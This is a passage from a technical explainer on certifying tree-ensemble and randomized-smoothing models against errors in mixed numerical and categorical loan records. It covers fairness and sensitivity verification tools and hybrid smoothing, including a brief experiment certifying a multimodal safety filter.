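Suppose the application is 4 points above the limit and two categories may be wrong. Picking the most damaging single change first, in tree 1, and then the next most damaging, in tree 2, gives a loss of 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 3.5, which looks safe. But making both changes in tree 2 gives 0.5 + 3.5 + 0.5 = 4.5, enough to reverse the decision. Filling in the knapsack table tree by tree finds this case:

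| Trees included | No category changed | Up to one changed | Up to two changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | **4.5** |

The work grows in proportion to the number of leaves and the number of allowed changes, so the verifier doesn't have to list the combinations of categories. But the model is weaker, as in Hammoudeh and Lowd's design, because employment type could interact only with fields in its own tree, and later trees couldn't correct that tree's mistakes about employment type. The published accuracy figures don't measure this loss, because they come from image and spam data, not from records in which a few categories carry much of the information.

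## Checking sensitivity and fairness over all possible records

A local certificate covers errors in one applicant's record. To check whether race could decide anybody's loan, a verifier has to search all possible records for two that differ only in race but get different decisions. This is harder than a local check, because neither record is known in advance and the verifier can't discard splits that lie far from an observed value. However, the bank needs to run the check only once for each model, so a search that takes an hour is acceptable.

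### Rules about pairs of records

A model is *sensitive* to a set of fields if changing only those fields can change its decision on at least one possible record. A model satisfies *individual fairness* if it isn't sensitive to protected characteristics such as race or sex. *Monotonicity* limits the direction in which a field can change the output. For example, a higher income must never lower an applicant's score when everything else stays the same.

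The bank's two-tree loan model isn't sensitive to housing. It approves applicants who are salaried or self-employed and have a debt ratio of at most 0.35, and refuses everyone else, whatever their housing type. The stricter version, which approves only totals above 1, is sensitive to housing, because it approves the salaried applicant on £38,000 if they rent but not if they live with family.

The three-tree loan model that Zhao and colleagues invented uses race directly. Adding up its leaves gives these scores, and the model approves the positive ones:

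| Age | Income | Race codes 0–1 | Race code 2 | Race codes 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 50 | below 300 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 2.32 |
| under 50 | 300 to below 600 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 2.32 |
| under 50 | 600 or more | 1.38 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 50 or over | below 300 | **−0.77** | **−0.62** | 0.30 |
| 50 or over | 300 to below 600 | 0.25 | **−0.62** | 0.30 |
| 50 or over | 600 or more | 1.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

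Race affects the scores of younger applicants but never changes whether they are approved. The model still violates individual fairness, because it refuses a 60-year-old with an income of 200 if the race code is 0, 1 or 2 and approves the same person if the code is 3 or 4.

The score isn't monotone in income either. For a 40-year-old with race code 1, raising income from 500 to 700 lowers the score from 2.27 to 1.38. The decision is monotone, though, because a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. This may satisfy a bank that only approves or refuses, but not one that also uses the score to set interest rates.

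Passing an individual fairness check doesn't rule out discrimination. A model with no race column automatically passes a check on race, even if it relies on postcodes that closely track race. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "sensitivity" partly for this reason, as fairness has many competing definitions.

### Tolerance and confidence

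Individual fairness compares only applicants who match exactly on every unprotected field. A bank may also want similar treatment for two people whose incomes differ by a few pounds. ε-κ-fairness, which Zhao and colleagues adopt from earlier work on neural networks, allows such differences. It requires f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of possible records x and x′ that meets three conditions:

- |xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≤ εᵢ for every unprotected field i
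- x and x′ differ in at least one protected field
- the model's confidence in its decision on x is above κ.

Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the outcome it predicts, so with two outcomes it ranges from 0.5 to 1. Setting κ to 0.5 effectively removes the third condition. Each field has its own tolerance, which Zhao and colleagues set to zero for unprotected categorical fields. Dropping the second condition turns the rule into a global form of robustness.

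Without κ, no model whose decision depends on a continuous number can pass. Suppose changing only an applicant's income can turn a refusal into an approval. Then there must be two incomes that differ by less than the tolerance but lead to different decisions. Call the approved applicant A and the refused one B, and let C be identical to B except for race. If the model refuses C, then A and C violate the rule. If it approves C, then B and C violate it. The model therefore fails even if it ignores race completely.

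The confidence threshold is meant to exclude such borderline cases. This works for a neural network because its output changes continuously, so its confidence is close to 0.5 at the boundary. A tree ensemble, however, can jump from a confident approval to a refusal. In the three-tree model, a 48-year-old with race code 3 and an income of 200 has a score of 2.32, or a confidence of 0.91, while a 52-year-old with the same income and race code 0 is refused. With a tolerance of five years, this pair violates the rule even at κ = 0.9. Much of the jump comes from the age threshold at 50, so a violation of ε-κ-fairness doesn't show that race caused the difference. The model passes at κ = 0.92, but only because its confidence never reaches that level for any applicant.

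A threshold can also hide unfairness. With no tolerance, the model's confidence is at most 0.68 for every applicant whose decision could change with race. It therefore satisfies the rule at κ = 0.7, although race can still decide whether anyone aged 50 or over with an income below 600 gets a loan. The threshold makes sense if the bank refers low-confidence cases to staff, but if the model decides them automatically, the check leaves out the people for whom race matters.

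### Searching with two copies of the model

To look for a violation, the verifier encodes the model twice, once for each record. It forces the two copies to agree on the unprotected fields, leaves the protected fields free and demands opposite outcomes. Write u for the shared fields, and s and s′ for the two versions of the protected ones. The solver then looks for values such that

score(u, s) ≥ δ and score(u, s′) ≤ −δ.

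If the verifier finds two records that differ only in protected fields but receive different decisions, they form a counterexample pair. If it proves that no such pair exists, the model isn't sensitive to the protected fields anywhere. To allow a tolerance in the unprotected fields, the verifier replaces each equality xᵢ = xᵢ′ between the two records with −εᵢ ≤ xᵢ − xᵢ′ ≤ εᵢ.

Ahmad and colleagues use δ to ignore weak reversals. They set δ = ln((0.5 + p)/(0.5 − p)), so a reversal counts only if one record has an approval probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other has one of at most 0.5 − p. At p = 0.15, δ is about 0.62. The three-tree loan model has no such pair, because every approval that a change of race could overturn scores at most 0.30. This condition on reversals is stricter than the one in ε-κ-fairness, which requires only one of the two decisions to be confident.

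The tool, SensPB, expresses the search as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are constraints on sums of whole numbers multiplied by yes-or-no variables. Each threshold on a field gets one such variable per copy, and each tree node gets a variable that records whether the input reaches it. Since the constraints need whole numbers, the tool rounds the leaf values. It always rounds in the direction that makes a violation easier to find, so a "not sensitive" result is still a proof. With the settings in the paper, rounding shifts each score by about 0.1, too little to turn a pair with the same decision into a counterexample at δ = 0.62.

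The researchers tested XGBoost models on one field at a time, with a one-hour limit per field. A plain SMT encoding timed out on 8 of the 13 models. SensPB averaged 16 seconds on a model of 200 trees trained on random data. It averaged about 20 minutes on a particle-physics model of 100 trees of depth 8, with some timeouts.

#### Hard even for trees with one split

Ahmad and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for a single protected field and trees of depth 3. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended this result to depth 1, where each tree contains only one test. Their proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a given list of whole numbers add up to a target.

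Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. Each number gets a tree that adds it to the score if its own yes-or-no field is "yes". Another tree adds −11.5 if the protected field is "no" and −10.5 if it is "yes". If the chosen numbers add up to 11, as 3 and 8 do, the score is −0.5 or +0.5 depending on the protected field. If they add up to 10 or less, both scores are negative, and if they add up to 12 or more, both are positive. The protected field can therefore change the decision exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution.

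This kind of hardness depends on numbers with many digits. A table of reachable totals, like the knapsack table for large-spread ensembles, solves the depth-1 case quickly if the leaf values have only a few decimal places. Varshney and colleagues also show that the depth-1 problem is easy when the number of unprotected fields is bounded. Fields interact in deeper trees, so neither method applies to them.

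#### A faster search

SViM, a tool by Varshney and colleagues, uses the mixed-integer encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues and adds constraints that the solver would otherwise have to derive. In the three-tree loan model, the third tree uses only age. Both copies have the same age, so they reach the same leaf, and the tree's contribution cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. For every leaf whose path tests no protected field, SViM adds the constraint that either both copies reach it or neither does. It then requires the remaining leaves to produce the whole gap of 2δ between the scores. Varshney and colleagues prove that these constraints exclude no valid pair. SViM also sets the solver's objective to maximise the gap, which steers the search towards promising regions.

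SViM solved all 1,290 two-class test problems within the limit of one hour each. On average, it was about five times as fast as SensPB, which timed out on 205 of them, and eight times as fast as the unimproved mixed-integer encoding. The largest models had 800 trees. On models with more than two classes, which SensPB doesn't support, SViM was about 15 times as fast as the unimproved encoding. Allowing up to five fields to change at once made the search faster, because the two copies then share fewer fields.

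These results matter for mixed records because the test data included German Credit, customer churn and the Adult income data, which all have categorical fields. The models encoded the categories as whole numbers, but the check still covers every change of the protected category, however far apart the codes are.

### Counterexamples close to real data

A solver can return any record that satisfies its constraints, however unlikely that record is in practice. When Varshney and colleagues checked an Adult income model for sensitivity to sex, the basic search returned an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week without pay and has both large capital gains and large capital losses. The model's prediction for this person depends on sex, but that is weak evidence that the model treats real applicants unfairly.

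SViM can keep the search closer to the training data in two ways. It can maximise a measure of how common the records are, calculated by multiplying together the frequency of each field's value in the data, as if the fields were independent. It can also find *cavities*, which are combinations of ranges in up to three fields that contain no training record, and exclude them from the search.

To measure the effect, the researchers computed the distance from the region containing each counterexample to the nearest training record, ignoring the protected field. The average distance fell from 0.57 with the basic search to 0.31 with cavities, 0.26 with frequencies and 0.17 with both. Because the categories are coded as whole numbers, these distances may partly reflect how the codes were assigned.

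In the check for sex, the improved search found a 46-year-old self-employed person with a doctorate who works 50 hours a week. This record is more believable, but it lists the person's relationship as "husband" in both the male and female versions. Multiplying frequencies can't detect the contradiction, because "female" and "husband" are both common on their own. Any pair that changes sex and keeps "husband" fixed will contain an odd record, so requiring all other fields to match can create unrealistic people.

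This matters if the records could occur. As in a local check, an impossible pair shows only that the bank left out a constraint. Rare but possible records still matter, because a fraudster can deliberately submit an unusual application, and an honest applicant from a small group may look unlike anyone in the training data.

Forbidding cavities can hide a violation, because the cavities may contain the groups that the training data represents poorly. Maximising frequency doesn't carry this risk, since it only affects which counterexample the solver returns. A bank that needs a proof should therefore exclude only impossible records and keep possible ones that are absent from its files.

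### How much of the input space is affected

A counterexample pair doesn't show how much of the input space the problem affects. In the three-tree loan model, race can change the decision for every applicant aged 50 or over with an income below 600. If all values within the fields' ranges count equally, these applicants make up about 30% of the input space, so the *fair share* is about 70%.

Zhao and colleagues compute this share with the tool BoxQTE. An SMT solver looks for pairs of boxes that contain a violation. For each pair, BoxQTE finds the part of the first box whose inputs form a violation with some input in the second. It then adds up the sizes of these parts, counting overlaps only once. With a confidence threshold, BoxQTE counts only inputs whose confidence exceeds the threshold.

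BoxQTE gives valid bounds even if it stops early. Suppose it has examined boxes that make up 80% of the space and found that 10% of the space is unfair. The fair share is then between 70%, if all the unexamined boxes are unfair, and 90%, if they are all fair. The gap between the bounds equals the unexamined share, so the program starts with the largest boxes. In one test, the gap after 250 seconds was 1.4 percentage points with this ordering and 60.5 without it.

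Zhao and colleagues trained XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3 on five datasets: Adult, German Credit, a Portuguese bank's marketing data, the COMPAS criminal-justice data and law-school records. BoxQTE found the exact share in all 25 tests without a confidence threshold, in 131 seconds on average. They compared it with a method, adapted from tools for neural networks, that repeatedly splits the input space and tries to prove each piece fair. The best version of this method finished 9 of the 25 tests within ten minutes. It was sometimes faster than BoxQTE when applicants had to match exactly, but no version finished any of the 15 tests with a tolerance of 10% of each numerical field's range.

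| Dataset | Protected field | Fair share of the input space |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | race | 100% |
| Adult | gender | 100% |
| Adult | age | 99.64% |
| German Credit | age | 99.96% |
| German Credit | gender | 97.81% |
| Bank marketing | age | 91.83% |

The checks for race and gender on the Adult data took less than a tenth of a second, probably because such small models hardly use these fields. On German Credit, age can change the decision in only 0.04% of the input space. The best of four testing tools found 1,930 such cases in an hour, while BoxQTE mapped the affected region and drew nearly a million from it in 32 seconds.

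These percentages are shares of all possible records. Real applicants cluster in small parts of the input space, so an unfair share of 0.04% could include many of them or none. A bank could get a more useful figure by checking how many past applicants fall inside the affected boxes. BoxQTE may also scale poorly to production models, because its computation grows with the number of pairs of boxes.

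### Counting regions with decision diagrams

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts regions instead of measuring their size. The thresholds in the ensemble divide each field into intervals, and a region combines one interval from each field. The three-tree loan model has three income intervals, three race intervals and two age intervals, so it has 18 regions.

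Their tool, XCount, represents trees as algebraic decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a graph of yes-or-no questions that ends in numbers. Identical parts are stored only once, and a program can add or subtract whole diagrams. In principle, XCount could add up all the trees in one large diagram, but for big ensembles this uses too much memory. It therefore splits the problem as follows:

1. It fixes two values of the protected field, for example race code 2 and race codes 3–4.
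2. It removes the branches that these values make unreachable in each copy of the trees.
3. It subtracts the copies tree by tree, adds up the differences and keeps the regions where the total is large enough.
4. It repeats this for every allowed pair of protected values and combines the results.

One region can appear in several of these subproblems, so adding up the counts would count some regions more than once. XCount keeps a random sample of the regions found, removes duplicates as new subproblems arrive, and estimates the total by dividing the size of the sample by the sampling rate. In the experiments, the settings guaranteed a relative error of at most 10% with a probability of at least 90%. Where an exact count was available, 99% of the estimates were within 10% of it.

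XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 tests on ten datasets, compared with 721 for the best general-purpose counting program and 153 for the single large diagram. The ensembles had 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, and each test had a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. Fewer than half of the tests finished when the ensemble had more than 400 thresholds, a number many production models would exceed.

XCount counts a region as sensitive if an allowed change shifts the score by more than a chosen gap, even if the decision stays the same. It also limits how many thresholds the change may cross, and the main experiments allowed one. With that limit and a gap of 0.8, 14 of the loan model's 18 regions are sensitive, although race can change the decision in only 6. The rule also misses one of those 6, older applicants with an income below 300 and race code 0 or 1, because the decision changes only at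 codes 3 and 4, which are two thresholds away. With whole-number codes, a bank should allow the protected category to cross any number of thresholds, which creates more subproblems.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. A count of sensitive regions doesn't measure this directly, because regions can differ greatly in size. Adding a threshold also splits regions, which can change the count without changing any decision. Counts are more useful for comparing models over the same set of thresholds. The researchers compared Adult income models this way, using different amounts of regularisation, a penalty that discourages unnecessary splits. Stronger regularisation reduced the number of sensitive regions and hardly affected predictive performance.

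For neural networks, Naik and colleagues describe two comparable tools. Fairify uses an SMT solver and shrinks the network by removing units that stay inactive. FairQuant reports how much of the input space it has certified as fair or shown to be unfair, and leaves the rest undecided when it stops. Neither tool has a confidence threshold, according to Zhao and colleagues.

| Tool | Model | Result |
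|---|---|---|
| Fairify | neural network | proof or counterexample pair |
| FairQuant | neural network | fair, unfair and undecided shares of the input space |
| SensPB | tree ensemble with two classes | proof or counterexample pair |
| SViM | tree ensemble with two or more classes | proof or counterexample pair, optionally close to the data |
| BoxQTE | tree ensemble with two classes | bounds on the fair share, exact if it finishes |
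| XCount | tree ensemble that produces one score | estimated number of sensitive regions |

### Monotonicity checks and glitches

The two-copy encoding can also check monotonicity. The verifier requires the second copy's income to be at least as high as the first's, keeps all other fields equal, and searches for a case where the second copy's score is lower. In the three-tree loan model, it could return the 40-year-old whose score falls when income rises from 500 to 700. As with the lateral-spreading models, a solver can find a violation that a dense grid of tests misses.

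If the bank computes the debt ratio from income, raising income while holding the ratio fixed means the applicant's debt payments rise too. To check whether a pay rise alone could hurt an applicant, the verifier should hold the payments fixed and let the ratio fall.

A designer can also enforce monotonicity during training, and XGBoost has an option for this. If every tree is monotone in income, so is their sum. In the loan model, the second tree is not monotone, because for applicants under 50 with race codes 0 to 2 its output drops from 0.70 to −0.19 once income reaches 600. A model with such a tree can still be monotone if another tree compensates for the drop, so requiring every tree to be monotone may exclude some accurate monotone models.

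A *glitch* is a small neighbourhood in which the model's output swings abruptly back and forth. For example, a model might approve an applicant at £41,900, refuse the same applicant at £42,000 and approve again at £42,100. An ordinary boundary changes the decision only once, so a search for glitches doesn't flag every income threshold, whereas global robustness without κ does. Glitches are common in well-known models. A mixed-integer program can search for them in boosted trees, although deciding whether a tree ensemble contains one is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. If the decision is monotone in income, income alone can't cause a glitch of this kind. Fields with no expected direction, such as age, still need a separate search.

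## Randomized smoothing for mixed records

Exact verification analyzes a model's internals, so it fails when the model is too large or has parts that a solver can't encode. Randomized smoothing uses only the model's outputs, so it works even for tabular foundation models. It runs the model on many noisy copies of a record, takes the majority vote, and bounds how much that vote could change if the record were slightly different. The bank has to use the majority vote as its decision, and the guarantee usually holds at a stated confidence level rather than with certainty.

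### Noise on the numbers

Suppose the bank rescales its numerical fields so that one unit of income is £10,000. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.25 to each of these fields and runs the model on the result. It repeats this many times and approves the loan if the share p of runs that result in approval is above one half.

The vote moves slowly because similar records produce mostly the same noisy copies. An error of £1,000 in income moves the cloud of copies by 0.10, which is only 0.4 standard deviations. For a given p, the vote is least stable when all the refusals lie on the side that the cloud moves towards. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, implies that no other arrangement loses more votes. After a shift of length r, the share of approvals is therefore at least

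Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. This stays above one half for every shift shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) established this radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If p = 0.95, then Φ⁻¹(p) = 1.645 and R = 0.41. If the other numbers are right, the income can be wrong by up to £4,100 without changing the vote.

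The bank can only estimate p. It uses a small batch of copies to guess the winning decision, then counts how many copies in a larger, separate batch lead to that decision. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns the count into a lower limit on p that is wrong with probability at most α. If 9,500 of 10,000 copies lead to approval and α is 0.1%, the limit is about 0.943 and the radius falls from 0.41 to 0.39. If the limit isn't above one half, the bank gets no certificate.

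The number of copies also caps the radius, because even when all N copies agree, the lower limit on p is α<sup>1/N</sup>, which is less than 1.

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on p at α = 0.1% | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.966 | 1.83σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

More noise makes each unit of σ a larger distance, but it also obscures the record's original values. With σ = 2, an applicant who earns £42,000 would often appear in the noisy copies with an income above £60,000 or below £20,000, and the model could hardly use the income field.

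### Noise on the categories

Adding Gaussian noise to a category makes no sense, so the bank randomly replaces the category. Suppose each copy keeps the recorded employment type with probability 0.7 and takes each of the other three types with probability 0.1. If the form lists "salaried" but the true type is "temporary", the copies come from a different distribution than they would have with the true type.

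| Type on the copy | Probability if salaried | Probability if temporary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| salaried | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1/7 |
| self-employed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| unemployed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| temporary | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |

The last column is the *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which a copy becomes more or less common when the category changes. The approval share falls most if the approvals come from the copies with the lowest ratios. With p = 0.95 again, salaried copies supply 0.7 of the approvals before the change but only 0.1 after it. Self-employed and unemployed copies supply 0.2 both before and after. The remaining 0.05 comes from temporary copies, which become seven times as common and so supply 0.35 after the change. The total is then 0.65, so the vote is still to approve.

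This calculation is a fractional knapsack problem, which means filling a bag when the last item may be cut to size. Here the bag must hold 95% of the original copies. The ratio jumps from 1 to 7, so a cutoff just below 7 selects 90% of the copies and a cutoff of 7 selects all of them. No cutoff selects exactly 95%, so the worst case uses half of the temporary copies. Because of the same jump, category noise has no simple formula like σΦ⁻¹(p).

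The bank could also blank out the category instead of replacing it. But a copy that still contains "salaried" could never have come from a temporary worker's record, so only copies with the category blanked count towards the bound. If the bank blanks each field with probability 0.25, the guaranteed share is at most 0.25 after one change and at most 0.016 after three, far too low for a majority. In their paper on hybrid smoothing, Delattre and colleagues therefore replace values at random when they test text that an attacker has extended.

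### One certificate for both kinds of change

The hybrid method adds category noise and Gaussian noise to every copy, independently of each other. A copy then has a categorical part z₁ and a numerical part z₂, and its joint likelihood ratio is the product

γ(z₁, z₂) = γ₁(z₁) · γ₂(z₂).

The factor γ₁ comes from a table like the one above. The factor γ₂ is the ratio of the two Gaussian densities, exp(Δ·(z₂ − m)/σ²), where Δ is the numerical shift and m is the midpoint between the two records. It rises smoothly from near 0 on the original record's side to large values on the other. The joint ratio therefore has no jumps, so one cutoff t can select exactly 95% of the copies without splitting an item.

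Write s for the recorded categories, s′ for the changed ones, and p₁(z₁ | s) for the probability that noise turns s into z₁. The share of the original copies with a joint ratio of at most t is

F(t; r) = Σ p₁(z₁ | s) Φ( r/(2σ) + (σ/r)(ln t − ln γ₁(z₁)) ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of categories. To certify a joint budget (d, ε), the method goes through these steps:

1. Estimate p from the vote and take its lower confidence limit.
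2. Choose an allowed category change s′ and set r = ε. Delattre and colleagues prove that a longer shift never raises the bound, so smaller shifts need no separate check.
3. Find the threshold t\* at which F(t\*; ε) = p. Since F rises steadily from 0 to 1, there is exactly one, and repeatedly halving an interval finds it. The program keeps the lower end of the interval, so rounding can only make the certificate weaker.
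4. Compute the approval share after the change, V = Σ p₁(z₁ | s′) Φ( ε/(2σ) + (σ/ε)(ln t\* − ln γ₁(z₁)) − ε/σ ).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every allowed category change and keep the lowest V. If it is above one half, the decision is certified.

In the loan example, with p = 0.95, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.10, changing "salaried" to "temporary" gives t\* ≈ 6.5 and V ≈ 0.54. Because the cutoff t\* is just below 7, the worst possible model approves nearly everything except temporary copies whose numbers have moved in the direction of the true error. These refused copies make up only 5% of the original copies. After the change, 70% of the copies are temporary and the model refuses about 66% of those, so refusals rise to 46% of all copies.

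Suppose the bank also adds noise to the housing field, keeping the recorded value with probability 0.7 and taking each of the other two with probability 0.15. Treating p as known exactly, the guaranteed shares are:

| Allowed change | Approvals, at least |
|---|---|
| none | 95% |
| numbers by 0.10 | 89% |
| employment type | 65% |
| housing type and numbers by 0.10 | 66% |
| employment type and numbers by 0.10 | 54% |
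| employment and housing types | 31% |

If one category is wrong, the largest numerical error the bank can certify falls from 0.41 to 0.14. If two are wrong, it can't certify anything, even if the numbers are exact.

These figures also show why the bank can't combine two separate certificates. The numerical error alone can lower the share by 6 percentage points, and the wrong employment type alone can lower it by 30. Subtracting both from 95% gives 59%, which isn't a valid floor because the true worst case is 54%. Applying the bounds one after the other is sound but gives a lower floor than necessary. Applying the category bound first lowers the share to 65%, and the Gaussian formula then lowers it to 49%, just too low for a certificate. The opposite order gives 29%.

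Delattre and colleagues prove that the worst-case model usually can't be described by one threshold on the category ratio and another on the numerical ratio. This complements the payment example, in which both checks passed but the record was unsafe. Two separate thresholds would apply the same numerical cutoff to every employment type that passes the category threshold, while the worst-case model above effectively applies a numerical cutoff only to temporary workers.

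The hybrid method takes only one vote, on the observed record, and calculates the rest, instead of taking a separate vote for each combination of categories. The bank therefore doesn't have to divide its error limit among the branches. In the earlier example with 8 categorical fields and 73 branches, separate votes of 10,000 copies each would take 730,000 runs of the model.

But separate votes leave the categories unchanged. If the hybrid method changes each of the 8 fields with probability 0.25, only about 10% of the copies keep all 8 original categories. A model that relies heavily on categories may then lose its clear majority and therefore the certificate. Separate votes may well certify more applicants when there are few branches and the model takes little compute to run.

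### Tests on census records and memes

Delattre and colleagues tested their method on tabular data only briefly, as a "sanity check". They used a linear classifier on standardised numbers and one-hot categories to predict whether people in the Adult census data had high incomes. Certified accuracy was still above 30% at ε = 1.9 with no category changed, but the method certified nothing beyond ε = 0.75 with two changed.

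The test confirms that the method can handle a mixed record, but it gives little evidence of the method's value to a bank. About three quarters of the people in the Adult data have the lower income, so a model that always predicted "low" would have a certified accuracy of about 75% at any budget. For a linear classifier, the bank could also use the exact formula for weighted sums in each branch instead of adding noise.

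Most of the experiments concern a model too large for exact verification. LLaVA-Guard labels a text and an image together as safe or unsafe. From a collection of hateful memes, the researchers selected 400 pairs in which the text and the image each pass alone but the combination is unsafe. Each token (a word or part of a word) in the text acts as a categorical field, and the pixels are the numbers. The attacker can append up to d tokens and shift the image by up to ε. On about 100 pairs where at least one method could give a certificate, the averages were:

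| Method | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| noise on the image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| noise on the text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| hybrid | 3.76, with one token appended | 3.07 |

Covering both kinds of attack therefore weakened the result only slightly. The loss was much larger when the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, which is closer to a wrong entry on a loan form. The average budget fell from 1.02 tokens with text noise alone to 0.33 with the hybrid method. Covering such changes requires adding noise to the whole text, which destroys much of its meaning. With a replacement probability of 0.25 and no image noise, the smoothed filter's accuracy was 32%, compared with 95% when only the appended tokens were noisy.

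The large image radii depend on an unusual voting rule. The filter calls a pair unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies are unsafe, so four unsafe votes in a sample of 10,000 are enough. With σ = 1, this rule adds 3.91 to the radius that a majority vote would give. The rule makes sense for a filter that must not miss unsafe pairs, but it could also flag many harmless ones. The certification tests used only pairs that the original filter labels unsafe, so they don't measure false alarms. If a lender used the same rule and refused any applicant with four refusals among 10,000 noisy copies, it would turn away nearly everyone.

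Each pair took about 500 seconds on an H100, a data-centre GPU, compared with 156 seconds for image noise alone. Nearly all of the 500 seconds went to running LLaVA-Guard on 10,000 noisy copies for several text budgets, and the hybrid calculation added less than a second. A faster version took 44 seconds but reduced the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average text budget from 1.48 to 1.23. The model behind a loan decision is usually far smaller than LLaVA-Guard, but 10,000 runs per decision would probably still be too slow for live fraud checks.

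### Exact smoothing for decision stumps

Sampling is unnecessary if the program can calculate p. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this for ensembles of *stumps*, which are trees with a single question. The method groups the stumps by field, so each field contributes a number of points that depends only on its own value. Because the noise is independent between fields, the contributions are independent too. A program can therefore calculate the probability of each total by adding one field at a time, as it would for the sum of several dice.

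Suppose that, under the noise, an applicant's income contributes 2 points with probability 0.9 and none otherwise. The debt ratio contributes 3 points with probability 0.8, 1 point with probability 0.15 and none with probability 0.05. Adding the two fields gives:

| Points from the numbers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.215 | 0.720 |

Listing every combination would take too long in an ensemble with many fields, so the method uses a dynamic program over a table of totals. It rounds the points to a fixed grid when it builds the model, which keeps the table small and the dynamic program fast.

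The program adds no noise to categorical fields. For each one, it looks up how many points the record would lose with the worst possible value. It then adds the d largest losses and shifts the whole distribution by that total. If being salaried is worth 1 point and the bank requires more than 3, the numerical fields must contribute more than 2, which has a probability of 0.935. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.38. If the worst employment type is worth 0 points, the numerical fields must contribute more than 3, so the probability falls to 0.72 and the radius to 0.15.

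The shift is exact because a category's points don't depend on the other fields. The resulting certificate holds with certainty, so it needs no confidence level. On a handwritten-digit task, computing the certificate took less than a millisecond per image, and the average certified radius was 33% larger than with 100,000 sampled copies.

Horváth and colleagues were the first to certify stump ensembles against joint changes to numerical and categorical inputs. They tested on the Adult dataset and a credit dataset, which have 8 and 7 categorical fields. The table shows balanced certified accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight even if one is rarer.

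| Dataset | Categories changed | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.50 | ε = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 77.5% | 73.9% | 68.1% | 48.7% |
| Adult | 1 | 66.0% | 61.7% | 53.9% | 34.3% |
| Adult | 2 | 51.4% | 46.2% | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Credit | 0 | 74.1% | 70.3% | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| Credit | 1 | 52.7% | 47.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% |
| Credit | 2 | 29.3% | 26.0% | 23.8% | 16.8% |

A model that gives everyone the same answer scores 50% here at any budget. Compared with this baseline, the certificates are useful against numerical errors, but on the credit data a single wrong category removes nearly all of the benefit. Leaving out the categories is a poor remedy. Without them, the credit model relied entirely on the noisy fields, so it scored 56.1% with no errors and 33.3% at ε = 0.50.

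Stumps can't represent interactions, such as a rule that penalises living with family only when income is low. The method doesn't extend directly to ensembles of deeper trees, because the dynamic program needs independent contributions. If one tree splits on income and debt ratio and another on income and housing, the same income noise affects both. Multiplying their leaf probabilities would give a wrong answer, and tracking the leaves together would bring back the huge number of combinations in exact verification. The shift for categories also fails, because the points a category is worth would depend on the noisy numbers.

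A single deep tree avoids this difficulty because each leaf is a box whose probability is easy to compute. An ensemble of deep trees would also avoid it if no two trees shared a field.

If each field of a stump ensemble has its own range, adding up the worst loss from each field already gives an exact result, as it does for a scorecard. Smoothing is useful when a single Euclidean limit applies to all the numerical fields together.

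### Voting with separate groups of fields

Hammoudeh and Lowd's design also gets its guarantee from a vote, but without noise. Small models each see a separate group of fields and vote on the decision. The decision is guaranteed to stay the same if the number of changed fields is at most half the gap between the winner's votes and the runner-up's, rounded down. All the one-hot columns of a categorical field have to go to the same model, or one changed category could flip several votes.

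The closest smoothing method is *randomized ablation*, which keeps a random selection of fields in each copy and blanks the rest. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the two on weather records, where the prediction had to be within 3°C, and on house sales in Ames, Iowa, where it had to be within 15% of the price.

| | Weather, separate groups | Weather, ablation | Ames, separate groups | Ames, ablation |
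|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a median guarantee of one field | 85.3% | 75.2% | 84.6% | 67.2% |
| Best median guarantee | 4 fields | 1 field | 3 fields | 1 field |
| Time per prediction | 0.1 ms | 310 ms | 0.35 ms | 380 ms |

Part of the accuracy gap comes from the type of model, because separate groups allow boosted trees while the ablation tests used linear models. But even with linear models, separate groups did better.

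The guarantee also covers errors in the training data. If one supplier provides the employment field for both old and new applications and gets every entry wrong, that still counts as one changed field. When there are three or more possible decisions, a run-off can strengthen the guarantee. Every small model chooses between the two leading decisions, including the models that first voted for another one. In the paper's example with four models, the run-off raises the guarantee from zero changed fields to one.

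The bank could also cover a small drift in every number by adding Gaussian noise to each small model's numerical inputs and treating every vote with a radius below ε as lost. In the earlier 9-to-2 vote, one unstable approving vote would reduce the number of category changes covered from three to two. The bank would have to divide its error limit among the 11 models.

### When categories become code numbers

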